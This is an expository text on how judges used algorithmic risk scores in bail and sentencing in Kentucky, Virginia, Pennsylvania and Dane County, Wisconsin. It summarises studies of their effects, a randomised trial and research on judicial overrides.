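In Kentucky in 2011, a court officer interviewed each arrested person, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge set bail in a few minutes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring table, which had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

The 22-year-old shoplifter from the PSA example would have got seven points for his pending charge, two for the missed court date and two for the earlier misdemeanor conviction. His total of 11 would have made him moderate risk. He would have got three more points and become high risk if the officer couldn't verify a local address or a means of support. The judge would have heard "moderate" or "high", but not the number.

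In June 2011, a new law required the call to include the risk level. It also recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted to reduce the number of people in jail, so it recommended leniency for all scores below 14. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases fell into these low or moderate groups, while judges had been requiring no money bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4.

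Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first evaluation of the law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), its main result was that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

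The share of defendants who left jail changed even less. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law. One reason it rose by four points rather than 13 is that many defendants can pay bail. When a judge drops the money requirement for someone who would have paid, the defendant saves money but would have been released anyway.

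Stevenson's 2018 study also found that missed court dates rose along with releases, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation had suggested that a court could release more people without more missed court dates.

Judges also varied widely in how often they released low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, even though the recommendation was the same for all of them. The median judge did so for 37% of these defendants, some did so for more than 70%, and others almost never did. The judges worked in different counties with different defendants, which may explain part of the spread.

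### Information or cover?

A recommendation might change a judge's decision because it tells her something about the defendant, or because it protects her from blame. Everyone can see her mistake if she releases a man who then commits a robbery, but not if she jails a man who would have behaved well. When the legislature has recommended release, she can say that she followed the recommendation.

Kentucky's law allowed Albright to separate these two effects. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and officers calculated it the same way afterwards. If a recommendation matters only for the information it gives about risk, adding one should have changed nothing, because judges could already get that information from the risk level. If it protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk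 defendants as before.

Albright sets this out in a simple model. Let M be the chance that a defendant misses court or is rearrested if the judge requires no money, and D the chance that requiring money keeps him in jail. Let B be the blame the judge expects if she is lenient and he gets into trouble, and J the cost to her of jailing him. She requires money when

M × B > D × J

Suppose D is 0.5, J is 1 and B is 4. The judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, B falls to 2 and her cut-off rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk now goes home without paying, although her forecast of his risk hasn't changed.

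Albright tested the two explanations on about 131,000 cases. After the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%. The high-risk group had no similar rise.

A narrower test compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 got a recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for 13 points and "high" for 14, and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the gap in judges' decisions before the law from the gap after it.

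| Period | Extra chance of avoiding money bail just below the line | What could produce the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | Risk label, felony record |
| After the law | 12.7 points | Risk label, felony record, recommendation |
| Difference | 6.2 points | Recommendation |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

This estimate may still include some effect of information. Officers did not have to mention the risk level before the law, so some judges may have started hearing it at the same time as the recommendation. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright compared decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges responded to the label in the same way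 throughout, they had been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

Another check was limited to people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. A judge can see without a score that such people are low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

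This is good evidence that a recommendation affects judges' decisions in a way that a forecast alone does not. It is weaker evidence that the recommendation works by giving judges cover from blame, because Albright did not measure how much blame they expected. Judges may instead have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it slightly easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright presents the results as consistent with cover but does not claim to have ruled out other explanations. The data also include less than three months from before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise.

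The explanation that risk scores give judges cover from blame is also less flattering than the usual one. It suggests that judges already thought some of these defendants could safely go home, but jailed them or required money bail to protect themselves. Showing such a judge how the score works would not help much, because she did not lack information.

Recommendations may also matter in other agencies. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, who decide whether to detain people facing deportation. According to Albright, release rates fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so unlike the Kentucky study, this one can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions.

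### Why did the same recommendation widen the racial gap?

One argument for recommendations is that everyone with the same score gets the same one. That makes treatment more equal only if judges follow the recommendations equally often for defendants with the same score. In an earlier draft of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) found that judges did not.

Before the law, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail even if every judge had followed the law. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

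The racial difference in the law's effect arose mainly because judges with more black defendants changed their behaviour less, rather than because judges treated the black and white defendants in their own courts differently. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. If the black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points larger, the judge's response was about four points smaller.

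In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were black, while in a handful the share was over 30%. Because judges followed the recommendation mostly in white counties, it mostly helped white defendants. Consistent with this, Stevenson's 2018 study found that the change in racial disparities disappeared once she allowed for different trends in different courts.

Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but this is a guess about motives. Judges in those counties could also differ from judges elsewhere in many other ways. The race results are less settled than the main finding, because the main text of the 2025 version leaves them out.

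### Virginia's tick box

Virginia used its score later in the process, after a conviction. In 1994, the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In July 2002, it introduced a risk score statewide to identify them. The score applied to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who faced jail or prison under the state's guidelines and had no violent convictions.

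*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* is the main evaluation. The conclusions here come from the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), and the detailed figures come from a draft with the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019).

The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor calculates it on a worksheet by adding up points for factors such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. The cover page shows the guidelines' recommended sentence range. If the score is below a cut-off, the official ticks a box beneath the range labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative is usually probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in jail. Judges can find the score itself on a later page.

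Judges had to give written reasons for sentences outside the guidelines. If the box was ticked, diversion counted as within the guidelines, but so did the ordinary jail or prison term. A judge could therefore ignore the tick without explaining why.

To test whether the recommendation affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores were just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were about equally risky, so a difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. People just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

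So judges did respond, but not very strongly. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it. According to the 2018 brief, the median judge diverted about 40% of them, the strictest judges around 20%, and the most lenient almost 70%. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan also found that the use of risk scores varied widely, and the judges they surveyed were divided about using them in sentencing.

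Prosecutors and defence lawyers also influenced some of this. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and both sides have the worksheet while they negotiate. The judge then often approves a sentence they have already agreed on.

### Did Virginia's courts do better with the score?

The jump at the cut-off shows that the recommendation changed some sentences, but not that courts did better than they would have without a score. To test whether they did, Stevenson and Doleac compared the changes in sentences and new convictions after July 2002 among people who were eligible for the score with the changes among people who weren't. Anything that affected all felony cases at the time, such as a general move towards tougher sentencing, should appear in both groups and cancel out.

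Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones, and the average hardly moved. If the score had helped courts choose whom to lock up, the same amount of jail and prison time should have prevented more crime. The published paper reports no detectable gains in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In the draft, Stevenson and Doleac add that courts appeared to use the score less over time, which suggests to them that judges did not find it useful.

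A small benefit could have gone undetected. Between 12% and 16% of the state's nonviolent offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing, and even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in who was reconvicted. Such a model can still sort many people into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but a court that sorts people slightly better will prevent only a few crimes.

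Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to offend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. They found instead that people who went to jail or prison because of which side of the cut-off they fell on had fewer new convictions for up to seven years.

### Judges with other aims

The treatment of young people seems to explain more. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so Virginia's worksheet adds points to their risk scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do.

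Judges and prosecutors often resolved this conflict by choosing leniency. The table shows outcomes for young defendants relative to older ones, both in practice and in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation.

| | Chance of jail or prison | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened after the score was introduced | Up 4 points | Up 12% |
| If judges had followed every recommendation | Up 15 points | Up 53% |

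Even with this leniency, the score left young people worse off, but by much less than if judges had always followed it.

A judge who gives a 19-year-old probation despite a high risk score may accept the forecast but think he doesn't deserve prison. Researchers in a laboratory experiment would count her decision as underreliance on the score if he reoffended. Studies that compare judges with an algorithm can therefore overstate how badly judges predict, because some of their apparent errors are choices about punishment. Stevenson and Doleac think this also applies to bail, where judges may dislike jailing teenagers even though the law tells them to consider only future conduct. When judges do disagree with the forecast, their accuracy is a separate question.

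In the published paper's simulation, if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how much weight judges should give a defendant's youth, which can't be determined from data on reoffending.

The results on race are mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, by contrast, the racial gap came mainly from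 differences between judges.

### A score as a political shield

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had an unexpected result that fits the idea of cover. The state introduced the score in 2001 so that judges could give high-risk offenders longer sentences. It raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cut-offs an offender's score exceeded. The worksheet did not recommend a shorter sentence for anyone.

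Judges responded to the higher limits. Offenders just above a cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet the average sentence fell after the score was introduced, so sentences for low-scoring offenders must have fallen by more than sentences for high-scoring ones rose.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Several judges told them that a judge suffers far more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. A low score gives judges a written second opinion, which makes them harder to attack for a release. Alternatively, judges may have overestimated how dangerous most sex offenders were, and the score may have corrected this, although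 it only ranked offenders and gave no actual rates of reoffending. Sex offenders made up only 3% of the sample, so the number of cases was also small.

If blame matters this much, how judges get and keep their jobs should affect how they use a score. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. The 2018 brief contrasts them with New Jersey's judges, whom the governor appoints. New Jersey's governors supported bail reform, and the state's jail population fell sharply after a reform that included a risk score. But that reform changed much else about bail, so the score and the method of appointment may explain only part of the drop.

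### Pennsylvania's "Additional Information"

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used risk scores for a while, but judges in Pennsylvania almost completely ignored the one their state had spent a decade developing. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people, including 15 criminal court judges, to find out why.

The state legislature ordered a risk score for sentencing in 2010, to help judges find people who might be suitable for alternatives to prison. The formula is public and produces a score from 0 to 18. Age adds five points for anyone under 21 and none for anyone over 49. An early version would have shown judges each person's score and how it compared with everyone else's. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission in charge received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, and many critics warned that the score would reinforce racial bias. In response, the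 commission removed the most controversial parts one by one.

When courts began using the tool in July 2020, all that remained of it was a small box on the sentencing form. The box reads "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing, but a judge can't tell from it whether the risk is low or high.

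Only two of the judges said they regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Others called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The most common reason for ignoring it was that they had no use for the advice. Some ordered a report in every trial case, others almost never did, and none of them wanted to change. Nearly half of the judges found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant.

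Many judges also didn't know what the tool was. All but two had some misconception about it, such as believing it showed them a risk score. Several asked Pruss where to find it on the form, and one doubted that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Training might not have helped much, since another judge was attending a training session by video call while talking to Pruss.

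Another objection was that following the advice could keep a low-risk person facing a short sentence in jail for longer. A background report can take 60 days or more, and some defendants spend that time in jail. One judge refused to make a defendant wait another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore a person's individual circumstances, and some raised concerns about racial bias. Pruss nevertheless argues that settled local habits, the commission's compromises and poor communication mattered more than distrust of algorithms. Most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and even enthusiastic supporters of other risk scores did not use this one.

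Defenders of transparency can reply, in part, that Pennsylvania published its formula but hid the result from the judge making the decision. Some judges wanted to see more. One asked for the calculation ("Show me the math"), and another would have preferred a label of high, moderate or low. A display like Virginia's might have had more influence. But publishing the formula did not mean that judges knew what was in it.

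Only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. They were probably more interested in risk scores than most of their colleagues, so if they ignored this one, their colleagues probably did too. People don't always know why they ignore something, so the judges' stated reasons are less certain than the fact that they ignored the tool. Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, but the commission's own figures support her main finding, since they show that judges ordered reports no more often after the tool was introduced.

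### Pooling the field studies

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*. On average, places that adopted a score had small reductions in detention and imprisonment, particularly for low-risk people, and a small reduction in reoffending. But when the researchers left out studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant. In a more recent review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent".

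Simply comparing Kentucky's courts before and after June 2011 could make the risk score look beneficial when it wasn't, because the comparison would include the effects of the whole 2011 law. That law ran to about 150 pages and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which changed who came before a judge. Albright dealt with this by leaving out every type of case that the new policing rules covered. A randomised trial, such as the one of the PSA in Wisconsin, avoids this problem.

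## Did the randomised trial in a court find better decisions?

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first known trial to randomise an algorithmic risk score in real court decisions. The trial compared hearings with the PSA, a transparent score, to hearings without it. Nobody saw a score with hidden inputs, so the trial can't show whether transparency makes a score more useful.

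### Odd and even case numbers

The trial covered the first hearing after an arrest, which in Dane County takes place before a court official called a commissioner. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes, according to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to leave jail. As in Kentucky, some defendants given cash bail pay it and go home. Some defendants given a signature bond stay in jail anyway, for example because of an immigration hold.

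A clerk numbered the cases in sequence. In even-numbered cases, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides got a printout with the three PSA scores, the defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation from the county's own matrix. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked the printout. In every case, the commissioner had the police account of the incident, heard from both lawyers and could look up court records.

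Sources differ on how many judges took part. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, say there was only one. Greiner and colleagues report that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, so someone else must have conducted the rest. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing before another official, Asmus, who called the case "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond instead of the $300 in cash bail the prosecution wanted. Even so, the trial's results almost entirely reflect Hanson's decisions.

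Hanson told the researchers how he read the printout. He started with the score for failure to appear and the missed court dates behind it. Then he checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor didn't always know about, and looked at the score for a new arrest. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he found too coarse. He also gave the recommendation less weight than the scores, because he doubted that it was based on evidence. He looked at the facts behind the scores, much as defenders of transparency would hope.

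He also thought it improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". When a researcher asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished".

A judge who consulted the printouts at later bail reviews also paid little attention to the violence flag. In his case, this was because he didn't know how it was calculated, although the formula is public.

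### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether the printout reduced mistakes. They judged each decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. A signature bond is a mistake if police would rearrest him, and cash bail is a mistake if they would not. Mistakes are hard to measure because nobody sees what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which is known as the selective labels problem.

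Random assignment provides a way around this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the commissioner gives signature bonds to 750 in each. Police rearrest 200 of those 750 in the group without the printout and 180 in the group with it. Let N be the number of defendants in each group whom police would rearrest if everyone got a signature bond. Nobody can observe N, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random.

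The first row of the table below must therefore add up to N in each group, and the second row to 1,000 − N. These totals are enough to fill in the cash bail columns.

| On a signature bond | No printout, signature bond | No printout, cash bail | Printout, signature bond | Printout, cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police would rearrest him | 200 | N − 200 | 180 | N − 180 |
| He would stay out of trouble | 550 | 450 − N | 570 | 430 − N |

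The mistakes are the rearrests on signature bonds plus the needless cash bail:

- without the printout, 200 + (450 − N) = 650 − N
- with the printout, 180 + (430 − N) = 610 − N

The printout prevents 40 mistakes per 1,000 defendants, whatever N is. If N is 300, mistakes fall from 350 to 310. If N is 400, they fall from 250 to 210. The researchers can't tell which of these is true, but they don't need to know in order to measure the improvement. In general,

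change in error rate = change in share released and rearrested − change in share released and not rearrested

where "released" means given a signature bond. Courts can observe everything on the right-hand side.

The method assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. The interim report gives two reasons to doubt this. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision, so defendants could hear about it. When a defendant was referred for supervision, the pretrial office normally took the supervision level from the printout if there was one, and used its own judgement if there wasn't. If the level affects behaviour, N could differ between the groups. Greiner and colleagues don't show that either problem changed the results.

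### Did the printout change decisions?

The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, counting only each person's first arrest in that period. The researchers recorded missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violent crimes.

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, but cash bail recommended | 20.7% | 17.1% |
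| Cash bail, but signature bond recommended | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when he hadn't seen the printout and about three quarters of the time when he had, a rise of only 5.6 points. The agreement rate with the printout therefore overstates its influence. The printout didn't make him harsher or more lenient overall, since he required cash bail in about 25% of cases without it and 26% with it.

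Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate or in either kind of mistake for new arrests, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. They also found no sign that the printout helped the commissioner correctly override the recommendation, whether it was for cash bail or a signature bond. An earlier version with the same title, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports similar results for missed court dates and violent crime.

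Imai and colleagues publish the counts needed to apply the formula to new arrests, though from slightly older data. Without the printout, police rearrested 211 people with signature bonds and did not rearrest 494. With it, they rearrested 202 and did not rearrest 503. The share released and rearrested fell by 1.1 points and the share released and not rearrested rose by 0.7 points, so the error rate fell by about 1.7 points (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the printout could have reduced mistakes noticeably or increased them.

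### Would the recommendation have done better without the judge?

The data allow only a partial comparison between the commissioner's decisions and the recommendations, because no defendant in the trial had his bail set by the recommendation alone. In the group without printouts, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the recommendation was cash bail, and their behaviour is on record. He also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had been given one.

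Suppose that 150 of the 195 stayed out of trouble and police rearrested 45. Following the recommendation for these people would have led to 105 more mistakes than the commissioner made. Even if the recommendation had been right about all 89 of the others, following it would still have led to 16 more mistakes overall. But if only 135 of the 195 had stayed out of trouble, the difference would be 75, and the unknown cases could reverse it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible results in this way, using both groups to narrow the range.

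In the trial, following the recommendation would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did. The recommendation was for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioner required it in about 25%. There was generally no significant difference in how often each would have led to a signature bond for someone whom police then rearrested.

Whether this makes the recommendation worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the score makes classification worse. For new arrests, though, the commissioner does clearly better only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a rearrest. If the two are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive. In the 2024 version, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime,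 so the commissioner did better on violent crime even if needless bail counts for much less than a violent arrest. The recommendation did not do clearly better under any weighting tested, from 0.01 to 100.

For non-white defendants, replacing the commissioner with the recommendation would have led to significantly more mistakes about new arrests, even with both kinds of mistake weighted equally. For white defendants and for women, the comparison was inconclusive at every weighting. Showing the commissioner the recommendation had no detectable effect on his accuracy for any group.

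These results concern Dane County's matrix as well as the PSA, and the county could make the matrix more lenient without changing the scores.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioner did. The test used one older model with one set of instructions, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do.

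Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the cases in which a printout would help most. They concluded that the commissioner should see one only when the violence flag is on and both other scores are relatively high. Even then, they estimated that showing it would prevent about one mistake per 100 cases compared with never showing it.

### What if cash bail makes no difference?

When decisions are judged only by what people would do on a signature bond, requiring cash bail counts as correct even if it prevents nothing because police would rearrest the person anyway. Such cases are common. Police rearrested 22% to 24% of defendants who had to post cash bail, compared with 29% to 30% of those with signature bonds.

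In their earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues tried to deal with this by dividing defendants into three groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would do so only with cash bail, and those who would get into trouble either way. For missed court dates, they estimated that these groups made up 67%, 13% and 20% of defendants.

Estimating the groups required the stronger assumption that the researchers had recorded all the information the commissioner used that also predicts behaviour. They admit this may be false, because defence lawyers sometimes told him about a defendant's job or family. They checked how the results would change if he had acted on information missing from their data. The results were largely consistent, though much less certain for women.

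This analysis also found little overall effect. The printout appeared to make the commissioner more lenient towards women at every risk level, and stricter towards men at higher risk of a violent arrest. It seemed to widen an existing gap in how he treated men and women, but did not detectably affect racial differences. The sample included only 400 women, so the finding about them is tentative. The later paper found no significant change in accuracy for either sex, which is compatible with the earlier result because a change in leniency can leave the number of mistakes the same.

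*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for all 30 months. With more data, the effect on decisions was clearer. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. But police rearrested 28% of all defendants in the group with printouts and 27% in the other group, not a significant difference. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

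The summary offers two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Selective labels weaken this evidence, because if the commissioner was good at choosing which high-scoring people to release, the score would seem less predictive than it is.

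The other explanation is that bail decisions hardly affect what defendants do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the decision, which limits what any score could have achieved. If the printout changed about 6% of decisions, and bail mattered for 5% of those defendants, it changed the behaviour of about three defendants in 1,000. The trial could not have detected such a small effect on rearrests. The unchanged rearrest rate is therefore good evidence that the PSA did little for public safety in the county, but weak evidence about whether it helped the commissioner judge defendants better.

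### How much can the trial rule out?

The error rate is a better measure of the commissioner's judgement, but 1,891 cases are too few to estimate it very precisely. If the printout changed 6% of decisions and every change corrected a mistake, the error rate would fall by six points. That is within the seven-point margin of error from the simple calculation above, so the trial could have missed even that improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and their adjustment for defendants' characteristics should narrow the margin somewhat. The printout may also have changed more than 6% of decisions, if some moved away from the recommendation while others moved towards it.

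The paper's data cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and its results are presented as an illustration of the method rather than the final analysis. Using all the cases would cut the margin of error to between four and five percentage points, which would be enough to detect a large improvement but not a reduction of one or two mistakes per 100 cases.

The commissioner may also have learned from the printouts and used that knowledge in cases without them. Hanson said that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing what the scores would have been in odd-numbered cases. He also sometimes saw the same defendant again after another arrest. If his guesses influenced his decisions, the two groups would have been treated more alike, and the trial would have underestimated the PSA's effect.

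Raji and Liu argue that the way a trial provides scores can affect how a judge responds to them. In one of their models, a judge who sees scores more often becomes more willing to follow them. Suppose her own decision would differ from the recommendation in 30% of cases. If she sees the recommendation in half of all cases, she follows it in 40% of those disagreements. If she sees it in every case, she follows it in 60%. The trial would show that seeing the recommendation changes 12% of her decisions (0.3 × 0.4), while adopting it for every case would change 18% (0.3 × 0.6).

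In a second model, a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings. She may respond to a smaller share of them when she sees more, so a trial that shows her half the scores would instead overestimate their effect. In a third model, she loses trust in the score as she sees it make mistakes.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in one case affected later decisions and found no significant effect. But Raji and Liu point out that this test depends on the order of the cases. It would miss a steady change in the commissioner's behaviour caused by seeing printouts in half of all cases, because that share is the same in any order.

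They also used the Dane County data to simulate trials with two or three judges. Changing how often each judge saw scores changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The data included only 154 non-white women, and the researchers assumed how the simulated judges would behave. The simulations show that a trial's design could matter a lot, but not that it did in Dane County. One way to find out would be to assign some judges to see scores in every case and others never to see them, which requires a court with many judges.

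These results don't show how other judges would respond. Dane County's commissioner already gave signature bonds in three quarters of cases, and lawyers from both sides appeared before him. A court with harsher judges or less information at the hearing might benefit more.

### Have other courts run trials?

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the Dane County trial, has started others. Greiner and colleagues mention three in another state that assign people rather than hearings, so a defendant who is arrested again stays in the same group. This prevents a judge from seeing someone's score at one hearing and remembering it at a later one where it is supposed to be withheld. But the same judge can still see scores for some defendants and not for others, so this design doesn't solve the problem Raji and Liu describe. The lab's plans for Polk and Linn counties in Iowa called for two years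 of random assignment and two more of follow-up. In January 2024, Griffin and colleagues said they were still checking whether their explanations for the Dane County results held elsewhere, and promised to report the combined findings.

*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December 2019 memo, announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, without waiting for the results of its own trial. The summary of the final report appeared four years later.

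## When officials override a score, are they right?

A court that gives judges a risk score also has to decide how freely they may depart from it. In the experiments, participants who departed from a model's forecast usually made their own forecast worse. But judges and caseworkers know more about a case than someone reading five facts on a screen, so some of their overrides may correct mistakes. To check, researchers need to know what happened, or would have happened, to the people in cases where officials overrode the score.

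### What could an algorithm have done with the same defendants?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the random assignment of judges to estimate that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

In the earlier example, a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 12 of them. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and police rearrest 25. An algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90 and select the 30 with the highest predicted risk for jail, leaving 60 free. Researchers know how all 90 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If the algorithm's 30 include 18 of the 25 people whom police rearrested, only 7 of the remaining 60 were rearrested, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 60.

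The algorithm has then outperformed the strict judge, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. But this method can only test making a lenient judge stricter, so simulating a new policy for a whole court still requires assumptions about some jailed defendants.

In the working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) report almost identical gains and find that the algorithm could achieve them while reducing the share of black and Hispanic people in jail. They also trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior, and concluded from this that judges seem to treat noise as information.

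None of these judges was overriding the algorithm, since the researchers built it afterwards.

### Comparing each judge with an equally lenient algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges who had risk scores, between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, judges got a report with one score for missing court, another for a new arrest, all the facts behind the scores, and a recommendation. The model was transparent, because judges had also learned how the points add up. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

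A judge may override because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did, or because she thinks the tool has misjudged this defendant. To isolate her judgement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compare her with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants:

difference = misconduct rate among people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

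Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again. A difference above zero means that her choices made things worse.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm's list is the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, and 70 people are on both lists. The comparison then depends on the 10 people who are only on her list and the 10 who are only on the algorithm's. If 3 of her 10 commit misconduct and 1 of the algorithm's 10 would have, her disagreements led to two extra cases of misconduct. If a judge is more lenient than the tool but agrees with its ranking, the two lists are identical and the difference is zero.

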